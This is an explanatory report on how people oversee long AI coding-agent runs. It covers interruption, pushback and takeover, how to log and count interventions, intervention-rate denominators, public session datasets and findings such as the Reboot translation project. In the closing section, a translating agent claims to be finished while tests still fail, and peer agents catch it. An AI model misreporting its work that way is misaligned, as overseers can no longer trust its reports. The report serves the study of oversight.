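# Human interventions in long AI agent runs: what the logs show about oversight

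## What a long agent run is and how people intervene in it

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by calling tools. It can run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages, and it uses the results to decide what to do next. Software engineers were the first to use agents on a large scale. A person asks the agent to fix a bug or speed up a slow program, and the run may last half a minute or two days. During the run, the person can refuse a single action, stop the agent, correct it, or do part of the work by hand. An intervention is any human act that changes the course of a run in this way.

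The software around an agent usually keeps a log, which includes many of the interventions people make. This makes logs an attractive source for studying how people oversee AI systems in practice. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) describes the existing research on this subject as largely conceptual. However, logs show what people noticed, and oversight also depends on what they missed.

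### The loop, the turn and the session

An agent works in a loop. The model receives the instruction, a list of available tools and the conversation so far, then produces text, requests one or more tool calls, or does both. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running one command or making one edit to a file. The surrounding software executes the calls and returns the results to the model, and the loop repeats until the model responds without requesting a tool call.

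Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also makes a coding agent called Claude Code. *Agent loop*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, uses the example of a request to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures. It reads two files, edits one, runs the tests again, and reports that they pass.

That page counts each pass through the loop as a turn, so the small repair takes four turns. Studies of oversight need a larger unit that measures how long a person leaves the agent alone. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions with its models, defines a turn as the whole period from when the agent starts working to when it stops because it has finished, it has a question or the user has interrupted it. The repair is one turn by that definition.

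A session is a connected series of turns on one piece of work. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the program writes each message, tool call and result to a plain text file on the user's computer. This file is a fairly full record of what passed between the person and the agent, but it doesn't show what the person was doing in other windows.

### An invented run of two hours

Ines maintains the software for a mail-order shop. Every night a job exports the day's orders to a file for the accounts department, and lately the job has been running out of memory. At 9:00 she tells a coding agent to make the job process the orders in batches and to open a pull request, a proposed change that people can inspect before merging it into the main code. Her settings let the agent edit files and run the test command without her approval, but most other commands require it.

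The agent reads the export code and runs the tests. At 9:06 it requests a command that installs a small library, and a permission prompt appears on Ines's screen so that she can approve or refuse that one action before it runs. She is on the phone and approves it at 9:10. The four-minute wait does not end the agent's turn. Her approval does not count as an intervention because it doesn't change what the agent was going to do, but a refusal would have counted.

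At 9:31 she glances at the terminal and sees the agent rearranging the output file's columns, which the accounts software reads by position. She presses the Escape key, which cancels the command in progress, and tells the agent to keep the columns as they were. When a person halts the agent in the middle of a turn like this, it is called an interruption.

At 10:04 the agent pauses on its own (an agent-initiated stop) to ask whether a job that crashes halfway should resume from the last finished batch or start over. Ines is in a meeting and answers at 10:15.

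At 10:38 the agent reports that the work is complete and all tests pass. Ines tries the job on a copy of last month's orders, finds that the refunded orders are missing, and tells the agent at 10:44. Her message is a pushback, which is a correction made after a turn has ended. The agent fixes the fault in eight minutes.

She reads through the changes and notices a function that duplicates an existing one, but lets it pass. The last step is to change the schedule on the live server, which she does herself because she does not let agents touch that machine. This is a takeover, meaning that a person does the next part of the work instead of the agent. At 11:00 she merges the change.

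The session contains four turns, about an hour and a half of agent work and three interventions. Nobody has noticed that the job will export some orders twice. The agent split the day into hourly batches using local time, and on the night in October when the clocks go back, the hour from 1 to 2 a.m. occurs twice, so the job will export that hour's orders both times.

### How long agents work unattended

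A long run is agent work that goes on for many steps, from tens of minutes to days, with little human input. Ines's run is easily long by the standard of everyday use. In the interactive Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, the median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Those figures are now dated. In *Running auto mode in production*, an August post on Anthropic's blog, Vorwerck (2026) reported that Claude Code was working nine times longer between interruptions than under its previous default settings, because sessions paused less often.

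At the end of 2026, the longest unattended agent runs last for days. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model worked on ambiguous engineering tasks "for days" in the company's own tests, and it could coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are agents that the main agent assigns parts of the task. Hu (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, describes a multi-day run in which coding agents went through more than 70 rounds of development and produced a playable first-person shooter without human help. In day-to-day work, a night may be a more typical length for an ambitious run. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m., with three pull requests ready in the morning. These single cases and vendor tests show that such runs happen, but not how common they are.

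These durations are different from the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, estimates for each model, though people sometimes confuse the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the time horizon as the task difficulty, measured in hours of expert human work, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability, such as 50%. Agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would, so a ten-hour time horizon does not mean that the agent runs alone for ten hours.

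### Three ways of supervising

In principle, a person has the most control when they approve each action. In Manual mode, described in Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Seeing an action beforehand matters most when it can't be undone. Claude Code can restore files it has edited from saved copies, but it has no such copy of a remote database.

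Answering prompts takes attention, and a long run can produce dozens of them, so people fall into approving them by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives this habit as one reason for moving most of these decisions to an automated check, which blocks the actions it classifies as risky. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the person. Passing a decision to a person in this way is called escalation.

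Because of the change of default, a log from late 2026 will probably contain far fewer permission prompts than one from a year earlier, even if users are exactly as careful as before. The automatic mode also nudges the model to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so agent-initiated stops may become rarer too.

A person can let the agent act freely while watching its output and interrupting when needed. A Claude Code user can stop the agent or type a correction while it works. The agent reads the correction once the current tool calls finish and adjusts within the same turn. Such a correction is an intervention even though it doesn't stop the agent. Anthropic sees experienced users shifting towards watching and interrupting. They approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often.

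By contrast, the 17 experienced developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in July and August 2025 rarely watched an agent in real time. Some took an unusually long run as a hint that something had gone wrong. The two findings may be compatible, since a person who only glances at the screen can still interrupt, as Ines did. The developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, also tended to hand over small tasks that finished quickly. Neither source offers much evidence on whether anyone can usefully watch a run for seven hours, let alone one with hundreds of subagents.

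The 17 developers talked most about reviewing the work afterwards. The person lets the agent finish, then reads the changes, runs tests and tries the program. Holloran (2026), in *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, describes a current example. Five times a day, a small computer starts an agent that works on eight of his code repositories and opens pull requests, which he reviews and merges.

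Review suits long runs because nobody has to be awake while the agent works. But it comes too late to prevent damage the agent has already done elsewhere. Reviewers must also read a lot of code they didn't write, which several of Dhanorkar's interviewees found hard. Some also felt they had to reread everything after each repair, in case the agent had changed something else.

People mix these methods. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he relies on the automated check for most work but goes back to verifying each tool call by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. Much oversight also happens before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers wrote standing instructions, forbade certain commands and worked out a plan with the agent. A good plan prevents failures that would otherwise have required intervention, so a log with few interventions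 may be the result of careful preparation.

### From a failure to its repair

However a person supervises, a failure is repaired only if someone notices it, that person acts on it, and the action works. The four failures in Ines's run reached different points in this sequence.

| What went wrong | Did she notice? | Did she act? | Did the act work? | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns in a new order | Yes, during the turn | Yes, by interrupting | Yes | The halted command and her message |
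| Refunded orders missing | Yes, after the turn | Yes, by pushing back | Yes | Her message and the repair |
| Duplicate function | Yes | No | – | The edit that created it |
| One hour exported twice in October | No | No | – | The edit that created it |

The duplicate function and the doubled hour look the same in the log because in both cases the agent made an edit and nobody objected. Ines judged the duplicate function harmless, but the doubled hour is an unnoticed failure, meaning that no person reacted to it while they could still prevent it or easily undo it.

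Logs record a person's intervention more clearly than the failure that led to it or the moment the person noticed it. Some failures produce an error message or a failing test, but many produce neither. Noticing appears in the log only if the person then writes or does something.

Even when a person acts, the log may not record it. If Ines had repaired the missing refunds in her own editor, the session log might have contained only a note that a file had changed on disk. Claude Code adds that note if the agent has read the file before. Logs do contain some evidence of whether an act worked, such as a failing test that passes afterwards. But one developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that redirecting an agent did not get it back on track, so the developer would stop it, rewrite the instruction and start over. If the restart opens a new session, the failure and the recovery are in separate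 logs.

People also intervene when nothing has failed, so an intervention in the log doesn't always indicate a failure. Ines, for example, took over the server schedule on principle.

A count of interventions alone can't show how many failures people missed, because the log doesn't record the share they noticed. Let F be the number of failures, n the share that people notice, a the share of noticed failures they act on, and w the share of those actions that work. The log then holds roughly F × n × a interventions that respond to a failure. The catch rate, the share of failures that people actually stop, is n × a × w. Suppose people act on everything they notice and every action works. If they notice half of 40 failures, the log holds 20 interventions and 20 failures slip through. If they notice a tenth of 200 failures, the log also holds 20 interventions, but 180 failures slip through.

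Anyone with such logs will usually want to know when and why people intervene, what they miss, and whether the records are useful for more than description. Logs give the best evidence of when people intervene, because most interventions are recorded. People's reasons for intervening often have to be inferred from what they typed. Finding out what people miss requires evidence from outside the log, such as a later fault report or a second reviewer's check of the finished work. The large data sets mostly cover ordinary sessions of short turns, and there are only small case records for runs of many hours.

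There are two main proposals for using the records. One is to treat the intervention rate, the number of interventions divided by some unit such as turns, sessions or hours of agent work, as a measure of safety. But a falling rate could mean better agents or less attentive people, the same problem as with the 20 interventions. The other proposal is to train agents on the records so that they learn when to ask for help. But the moment when a person intervened may not be the moment when the agent should have asked. Ines interrupted at 9:31 because she happened to look up then, but the agent should have asked about the columns before it touched them.

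## Recording interventions so that they can be counted

Interventions are hard to count in a coding agent's session file because the file is a transcript. The interruption is the only one of Ines's three interventions that leaves a standard marker, a line noting that the user interrupted the request. Her pushback about the missing refunds looks like any other message, and her change to the live server is absent from the file because the agent had no part in it. Counting interventions first requires turning the transcript into a list, with one record per intervention and the same fields in each.

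### The event record

Seven fields are enough to answer most questions about an intervention: the time, who acted, the type of event, the agent's last action, the permission setting, the stated reason and the outcome. A session number and a turn number link the record to the work before and after it. This is a complete record of the moment when Ines saw the columns move.

| Field | Entry | Who or what supplies it |
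|---|---|---|
| Session and turn | Order export, turn 1 | Software |
| Time | 9:31, after 31 minutes of the turn | Software |
| Who acted | Ines, supervising | Software |
| Event type | Interruption | Software |
| Agent's last action | Started the test command, after editing the file that sets the column order | Software |
| Permission setting | Edits and tests run freely, most other commands need approval | Software |
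| Stated reason | "Keep the columns as they were" | Ines |
| Outcome | Agent restored the order in turn 2; order correct at the 11:00 merge | An analyst, later |

Software can also refuse actions, so it isn't always obvious who acted. Claude Code can export its events to a company's own monitoring system, and Anthropic's documentation lists a source for every permission decision. The source may be a stored setting, a hook (a script that runs automatically at that point) or the person at the prompt. A rejection is an intervention only if the person chose "No" or dismissed the prompt. The labels also change between software versions. Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded some failed permission requests as refusals by the user, so the number of recorded refusals could fall after an update even though nobody behaved differently.

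Interruptions are easy to record as an event type, but someone has to read a message to know whether it is a pushback. In *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which covers a public collection of coding sessions, two people sorted messages into corrections, rejections, failure reports and ordinary messages, and they agreed on 80 out of 90. A small language model then labelled the full collection. On 100 messages with agreed human labels, it chose the right category for 67 and correctly judged whether the message was a pushback for 79. With errors this large, a small change in the measured pushback rate is weak evidence that people are pushing back more or less often.

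Every record should include the permission mode because it can change during a run. Claude Code logs each change, so an analyst can work out which mode applied at any moment. Without the mode, an analyst couldn't tell whether refusals dropped only because permission prompts had stopped appearing.

The field for the stated reason should contain the person's own words and stay empty if they gave no reason. Ines told the agent what to do but didn't mention that the accounts software reads the columns by position. An analyst who infers that reason should record it in a separate field, so that someone else can compare it with what she wrote.

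The outcome needs one entry at the end of the session and ideally another after the code has been in use for some weeks, because nobody can fill it in at 9:31. If the record also includes the identifier of the commit, the saved set of changes that the session produced, whoever repairs the code months later can trace the fault back to the session. With detailed logging switched on, Claude Code records this identifier when the agent makes the commit itself.

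The list also has to include the turns in which nobody intervened, the prompts that people approved and the stops that the agent initiated, because intervention rates can't be calculated without them.

### Choosing the denominator

Suppose a team compares its logs from January and September. Between those months, its developers started giving the agent larger tasks, and the average turn grew from 3 minutes to 30.

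| | January | September |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 100 | 100 |
| Turns | 1,000 | 400 |
| Tool calls | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Hours of agent work | 50 | 200 |
| Interventions | 100 | 80 |
| **Interventions per 100 turns** | **10** | **20** |
| **Interventions per hour of agent work** | **2.0** | **0.4** |
| Interventions per session | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Interventions per 1,000 tool calls | 10 | 2 |

The rate per turn has doubled, while the rate per hour has fallen by four fifths. Both figures are correct, because a longer turn gives a person more time to intervene. The rate per turn can therefore rise even if people are no more inclined to step in than before. If a person interrupts at random moments, on average once per hour of agent work, the chance that they interrupt a turn of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*t*), or about 5% for a 3-minute turn and 39% for a 30-minute turn.

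The right denominator for an intervention rate depends on the question. A manager who wants to know how much attention the agents need should probably count interventions per hour of agent work. The rate per turn is better for judging how often delegated work is finished without intervention. The rate per tool call suits questions about single actions, such as how often people stop a command. Turns are a poor unit for long runs, because an agent that works for seven hours overnight completes only one turn.

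Sessions vary even more than turns. In *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues analysed a week of sessions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant with an agent mode. The median session lasted about 4 minutes, but the mean was over an hour. A few very long sessions can therefore dominate a per-session average.

Measuring interventions per hour also has problems. In the median Copilot session with more than one turn, the agent spent 80% of the elapsed time waiting for the user between turns, so the rate per elapsed hour would be roughly a fifth of the rate per hour of agent work. Claude Code keeps a counter of active time that excludes idle periods and separates the user's typing from the agent's work. A faster model also raises the hourly rate if people intervene at the same points in the task. If ten subagents work in parallel for an hour, the analyst has to decide whether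 to count one hour or ten.

Some interventions can only happen at certain moments, so their rates should count only those moments. A refusal rate, for example, should divide refusals by the number of permission prompts a person saw. Claude Code's interactive terminal labels an approval as the user's decision only when the user makes it, and labels later actions under the same approval as automatic. Non-interactive runs label those later actions as the user's decisions too. An analyst who mixes the two kinds of run will therefore count some automatic approvals as user decisions.

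Published intervention rates often use different denominators and populations. Anthropic found that interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. This doesn't contradict the higher interruption rate per turn among experienced users, because the staff figure tracks all interventions at one company over time, while the comparison of new and experienced users counts only interruptions. Publishing the raw counts of sessions, turns, tool calls and hours is safest, because readers can then work out the other rates.

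### Where the large data sets come from

Anthropic can link a Claude Code user's requests into whole sessions, so it can see how long the agent worked and when the user interrupted. For customers who build their own agents on its models, it sees only separate tool calls that it can't reliably join into sessions, and it can't see any human review that happens later in the customer's system. Claude classifies the tool calls, and for privacy reasons the researchers can't read the underlying conversations to check its classifications. In the checks they could make, Claude sometimes reported human involvement in a tool call where there was none. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people.

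Baumann and colleagues built SWE-chat from the sessions of developers who had installed Entire, an open-source tool that saves agent transcripts in the code repository and links them to commits. They searched GitHub for public repositories with these transcripts. Version 2, from September 2026, contains almost 18,000 sessions with full prompts and tool calls, and shows which committed lines came from the agent and which from the person. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository.

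The mix of users and agents in SWE-chat changes as it grows. Between the first version in April and the second, Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85% to 69%, and the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44% to 59%. That rise may be due partly to better agents and partly to a different set of developers.

SpecStory, another tool that saves chats with coding assistants, stores them as text files in the project folder, where anyone can find them if the developer publishes the folder. For *Programming by Chat*, Tang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected these files in March 2026 and removed 3,512 duplicates, which would have led them to count the same messages several times. More than half of the duplicates came from one developer's backup copies. Two thirds of the repositories had a single contributor, and the median repository had 15 commits over four active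 days, so the collection mostly shows people working alone on young projects.

That study left out command-line agents such as Claude Code because their exports mix the user's messages with tool output. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected the files again with those sessions included, and added the first version of SWE-chat. SpecStory's exports don't record which model the developer used, so they can't show whether people intervene less with newer models.

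*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) didn't depend on developers opting in, because GitHub runs coding agents on its own servers and anyone can open the logs for public repositories. The researchers searched almost two million public repositories with at least ten stars (bookmarks from other users) and collected the logs they found, including those of failed runs. They call each execution of the agent a session and a series of executions on one job a task. This report calls these turns and sessions respectively, so the dataset contains 635,886 turns and 363,624 sessions.

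People who use these cloud agents often respond in the pull request, where a comment can start the agent again. AgentLogs includes the pull requests and their histories, but the comment that started a run is often missing from the run's own record. Nearly all the runs are by one agent, GitHub's Copilot. The counts can also mislead, because for two weeks in late 2025 about 65% of the recorded sessions were requests for code review, which are rare at other times. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly logged these requests as agent sessions.

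The Copilot traces that Liu and colleagues analysed are far larger and come from users in the United States during the first week of June 2026. They contain times, token counts (a measure of text length), tool names and whether each call succeeded, but no prompts, model outputs or tool arguments. They are excellent for denominators, such as the number of tool calls in a typical turn. But they can't be used to tell whether a new message after a turn is a pushback, a new task or a thank-you.

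The table below puts the four outside data sets into the same units.

| Data set | Described by | Sessions | Turns or user messages | Includes what people typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, version 2 | Baumann and colleagues | almost 18,000 | 229,000 | Yes |
| SpecStory, editor sessions | Tang and colleagues | 11,579 | 74,998 | Yes |
| AgentLogs | Richards and colleagues | 363,624 | 635,886 | Yes, with gaps |
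| Copilot traces | Liu and colleagues | 13.5 million | 95.1 million | No |

Long runs are rare in all of these sources. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 55 minutes. Some sessions in the Copilot traces lasted three hours or more, but the user was away between turns for much of that time. A team that runs agents overnight will learn more from these data sets about how to record interventions than about how often to expect them.

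### What the logs leave out

Tang and colleagues point out that silent edits, which developers make in their own editor without telling the agent, are more common for some kinds of error than for others. Developers tend to complain in the chat when an agent breaks an explicit instruction or does much more than they asked, but they are more likely to fix a small coding error themselves. Chat logs miss these silent fixes, so they make disobedience look more common relative to small errors than it is. The researchers also undercounted takeovers, because they could count only those that the developer mentioned. This is less of a problem with web-browsing agents, because the person and the agent can share one browser that records what both of them do.

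SWE-chat offers a partial remedy. Baumann and colleagues replayed the agent's edits and compared the result with what the developer committed. People deleted about 30% of the lines that agents wrote. In a manual check of 100 deletions, the deleted code did not reappear in the commit in any form in 92 cases. The comparison only works for sessions that can be clearly matched to a commit, which were 48% of the total. It also doesn't show whether a person deleted a line because it was wrong or because they had changed their mind.

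Abandoned sessions are a larger gap. If a developer throws away everything the agent produced, there is no commit, and the transcript never reaches the public repository. Baumann and colleagues worked out how much this could affect their success score, a rating from 0 to 100 that a language model gave each session. The mean was 73.2. If a share *a* of all sessions were abandoned and deserve a score of zero, the true mean is (1 − *a*) × 73.2.

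| Share of all sessions abandoned | Mean success score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2 |
| 10% | 65.9 |
| 20% | 58.6 |
| 30% | 51.2 |

Nobody knows the real share, and a score of zero is harsh because someone may discard the code and still learn something useful from the attempt. But by this calculation, a fairly ordinary amount of abandonment could lower the score by more than 20 points.

Missing sessions could make the measured intervention rate either too high or too low. Suppose 20% of sessions are missing and the rest average one intervention each. If people intervened four times in each missing session, the true average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4, or 1.6. If they closed the window without intervening, it is 0.8. A team that logs its own sessions can avoid this problem by saving every transcript from the start of the session, whether or not the session produces code.

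Work that people reject later is also missing, because most of these records end at the commit or when the developer stops typing. If a colleague removes the code a month later, the session still looks like a success. AgentLogs can show whether a pull request was merged, but it doesn't collect commits or link later events in the pull request to particular runs. The failure of Ines's export job would appear in late October as a complaint from the accounts department, and only someone who knew which commit to look for would connect it with her session.

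The data sets also leave out some developers. SWE-chat and SpecStory cover only those who installed an extra tool and published their conversations. These developers were probably keener on agents than most, and few of them can have been working on private code such as a bank's. AgentLogs doesn't rely on volunteers, but it covers only public projects with some following, and only about 2% of those had used GitHub's cloud agents. Combining the data sets doesn't solve this, because none of the public ones covers private company work. The Copilot traces may well include such work, but they contain none of the text.

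### Personal data and secrets

The stated reason is often the most useful field but also the hardest to share, because people type customers' names, passwords and complaints about colleagues into prompts. The agent adds more sensitive information when it prints a configuration file or a table of orders, since the output goes into the transcript.

By default, Claude Code's exports leave out the text of prompts and the details of tool calls. Ines's record would then show how long her message was and that the agent ran a command, but not what she wrote or which command it ran. A company can count refusals from such records, but to sort interventions by cause it has to include the text and protect it. Records without the text can still identify users. The export from Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, always includes the user's email address, and Anthropic's *Monitoring* advises companies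 concerned about this to filter it out.

Researchers have to remove sensitive information from transcripts before publishing them. For SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues used one program to remove names, email addresses and phone numbers from every prompt and response, and another, TruffleHog, to remove credentials such as database passwords and access keys. They collected no images and used only repositories whose licences allow redistribution. Such tools catch standard formats well, but they can miss a phrase such as "the client in Leeds who sued us", which can identify someone without naming them.

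Other researchers release less. Tang and colleagues published their labels and session data but not the raw chats, and they quoted only from projects with permissive licences. Richards and colleagues kept users' login names but dropped the names, email addresses and biographies from their profiles. *TraceLab* (2026), a data set of developers' local agent sessions, is the strictest. It replaces all identifiers with pseudonyms and removes the text of messages and tool calls, keeping only their lengths, token counts and times. Other people can recalculate its rates but can't check whether a given message was a pushback.

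A team with its own logs can keep two versions. The full transcripts stay under restricted access for as long as analysts need to label them and check each other's labels. The event records, which use pseudonyms and give a category instead of the person's words, can stay available for years. The team should remove passwords and keys from the logs before labelling starts, and change any that were logged, since a deleted line may survive in a backup.

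## How often people step in, and at what point

In everyday coding sessions, people seldom stop an agent while it is working but often correct it afterwards. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted 4.5% of the Claude Code turns in SWE-chat and pushed back after 45.7%. Most of those turns were very short. In the few published records of projects that ran for days, a person acted at most once every several hours, usually in response to a request from the system.

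### Ordinary sessions

The median turn in SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions lasted about 20 seconds, and nine in ten ended within a minute and a half. In Anthropic's slightly earlier data, the median was about 45 seconds and barely changed from month to month. Only the longest turns changed much. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It then fell somewhat, perhaps because the number of users doubled by mid-February, or because people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. In SWE-chat, which runs to September 2026, the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes.

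It isn't clear whether the longest turns grew because models improved or because people became more willing to leave them alone. In Anthropic's data, the length of these turns rose smoothly across several model releases, but it should have risen in jumps if capability were the only cause. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses Claude Code telemetry from customers of an engineering analytics company, did find a jump. The 99.9th percentile turn lasted 70 to 100 minutes with the model Opus 4.6, went above 150 minutes when Opus 4.7 came out, and then settled near 90. However, the first people to try a new model may be those with the most ambitious tasks, so the spike is weak evidence about the model itself.

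A long turn doesn't always mean the agent did a lot of work. In a small sample of the longest runs, Jellyfish Research found an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another ran a scheduled check every ten minutes and produced no output.

The interruption rate in SWE-chat is more reliable than the pushback rate, which depends on a language model's labels. If the model mislabeled 21 messages in 100, as it did in its test, and every error went in the same direction, the true pushback rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, so the real uncertainty is probably much smaller, but the labels aren't accurate enough to make the decimal place meaningful.

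The definition of pushback is also broad. It includes users changing their minds about what to build, and the model that labelled the messages was instructed to lean towards pushback when an unclear message contained a word such as "undo" or "wrong". A pushback rate near one half therefore doesn't mean that agents fail half the time.

Both rates stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026 even though models improved a lot, perhaps because people handed over harder work as the agents got better. The rates also hardly depended on how much of the code the agent wrote. When the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed lines, people still pushed back after roughly 46% of turns, so developers who leave nearly all the coding to an agent don't necessarily accept whatever it produces. The type of work mattered more. Pushback reached 74% for messages about user interfaces, and requests to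 write code drew more interruptions and pushbacks than requests to explain or test it.

Changes to the agent's software can also lower the intervention rate. *Wink* (2026) reports a live A/B test of a system that automatically corrects a coding agent when it misbehaves. Engineers who had the system intervened 4.2% less often per session, and their agents used 5.3% fewer tokens. The effect is small, but because the test had a control group, it is better evidence of a cause than anything in the large observational data sets.

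### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

New Claude Code users, with around ten sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. But experienced users also let every action run without approval more often. According to Anthropic, the share of sessions run this way rose from roughly 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions.

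Anthropic's main explanation is that people change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Interruptions then partly replace refusals, because a user who has turned the prompts off can't refuse a bad action and has to stop the agent instead. For example, a new user and an experienced user might each object to 12 actions in 100 turns. If the new user refuses 7 at the prompt and interrupts 5, while the experienced user refuses 3 and interrupts 9, the experienced user's interruption rate is nearly twice as high. Anthropic's comparison covers interruptions but not refusals, so we can't tell from it whether experienced users object more often overall.

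Anthropic says the higher interruption rate may also reflect active monitoring by users with better instincts about when to step in. This is plausible, and some people who auto-approve everything clearly still pay attention. But there are several other possible explanations, including some that Anthropic raises.

One possible reason experienced users interrupt more often is that they take on harder tasks. Anthropic found that people interrupt more often on more complex tasks, so a shift towards harder tasks would raise the interruption rate even if users' habits stayed the same. Comparing new and experienced users on tasks of similar complexity would test this, but Anthropic, which measured both experience and complexity, reported their effects separately.

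Product defaults probably also explain part of the pattern. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked new users to approve actions unless they changed the settings, so some of the growth in auto-approval may be people finding the setting they already wanted. The default has since changed, which creates a natural experiment. If new users now interrupt about 9% of turns from the start, the old default was keeping the rate low. If they still start near 5%, experience matters more.

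Longer turns could also raise the share of turns that people interrupt. If people interrupt at a constant rate per minute, making turns 84% longer is enough to raise that share from 5% to 9%. Anthropic's post doesn't break down turn length by user experience.

The experienced users are also an unusual group. The comparison includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. These people may have interrupted often from their first week. People who tried the tool and gave up appear only among the new users. Following the same people over time would show whether users interrupt more as they gain experience or whether those who interrupt less tend to leave.

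SWE-chat gives little support for a general rule that experienced users interrupt more. The developers in the dataset had installed an extra tool to record their agents, so few of them can have been beginners, yet they interrupted at a slightly lower rate than Anthropic's new users. Their turns were shorter, which may explain some of the difference. On balance, the best-supported explanation is that interruptions replace refusals, an effect the old default strengthened. Better monitoring may add to the effect, but the published figures don't isolate its contribution.

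### Human involvement in larger tasks

People seem to be less involved in each step when the task is large. Anthropic estimated that, for agents customers build on its models, a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on minimal tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, or because complex tasks come disproportionately from experienced users.

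Involvement can mean giving instructions or approving actions, so it is a much weaker condition than intervention. Anthropic treats the percentages as upper bounds because Claude tended to overestimate human involvement. If it did so more for simple tasks than for complex ones, the true gap between them would be smaller than 20 percentage points. The sample also consists of single tool calls, so an agent that makes 500 calls counts 500 times as much as an agent that makes one.

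Jellyfish Research reports a sharper difference for Claude Code. It classifies supervision as low when the person is active for at most 30% of a turn's duration. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, 83% had low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile for duration. Much of this difference arises because activity is measured as a share of duration. A minute of typing is half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 90-minute turn, so the share falls in longer turns even if people type just as much. Interruptions and messages that add context also look the same in the telemetry.

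### The moment of intervention

A rate doesn't show whether people step in early, when a mistake is still cheap, or near the end. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) studies people who work alongside a web-browsing agent and defines four measures that together describe a user's habits:

- Frequency is the number of interventions divided by the total number of actions.
- Intensity is the number of steps the person takes divided by the number the agent takes.
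- Position is the average place of the person's steps in the run, where 0 is the start and 1 is the end.
- The handback rate measures how often the agent gets control back after an intervention.

If a person takes over for steps 20 and 21 of a 50-action run, hands control back, and then does the last two steps, the frequency is 2/50, or 0.04, and the intensity is 4/46, or about 0.09. The handback rate is one half. The average position is 0.70, which corresponds to step 35, when the agent was in control, so anyone using this measure should keep the individual positions as well as the average.

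In SWE-chat, users often redirect the agent after seeing its plan and before it edits any code. Claude Code has a planning mode in which the agent plans its work and then presents the plan. The tool call that ends this mode makes up only 0.1% of all calls, but it was the last call in 14.7% of interrupted turns.

This resembles a refused permission more than an interruption of work in progress, and objecting at that point is easy because there is nothing to undo. Excluding these cases lowers the share of turns in which people halted the agent mid-work from 4.5% to about 3.8%.

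Some interruptions end the session instead of redirecting it. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings. In one of the most common patterns, the user stopped the agent before it had produced anything useful and didn't continue.

### Six translations that ran for days

*Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (Wang, Paulsen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public record of interventions in long runs. The researchers built a system of agents called Reboot to translate six interpreters (programs that run code written in some language) from C to Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors.

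Reboot first removes features from the C program one or a few at a time until only a minimal version remains. It translates that version and then restores the features step by step. At each step, one agent writes the code, others test and review it, and a manager agent decides what happens next. The manager requests help if the work stalls for several rounds, usually five to ten, or if an agent declares the task infeasible. Another agent answers routine requests and forwards the rest to a person. In all six projects, that person was one of the researchers.

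| Program | Hours of running time | Requests for help | Answered automatically | Answered by the person | Hours per human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 36.0 | 13 | 12 | 1 | 36 |
| gnu-bc | 27.7 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 28 |
| picoc | 46.2 | 17 | 13 | 4 | 12 |
| mujs | 44.8 | 23 | 19 | 4 | 11 |
| wren | 46.2 | 27 | 19 | 8 | 6 |
| pocketpy | 90.5 | 40 | 29 | 11 | 8 |
| **All** | **291.4** | **125** | **96** | **29** | **10** |

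The person stepped in about once every ten hours of running time. The 29 interventions took roughly five minutes each, or less than two and a half hours of human attention in total. The running time excludes time the system spent waiting for an answer, so the table doesn't show how long a project would take if the person were asleep.

This rate is far lower than in ordinary sessions, partly because the agents pushed back on each other's work. When the translating agent said it had finished but tests still failed, the testing agent caught the problem and the manager agent sent the work back. A developer using a single coding agent would have had to tell it that the work wasn't finished.

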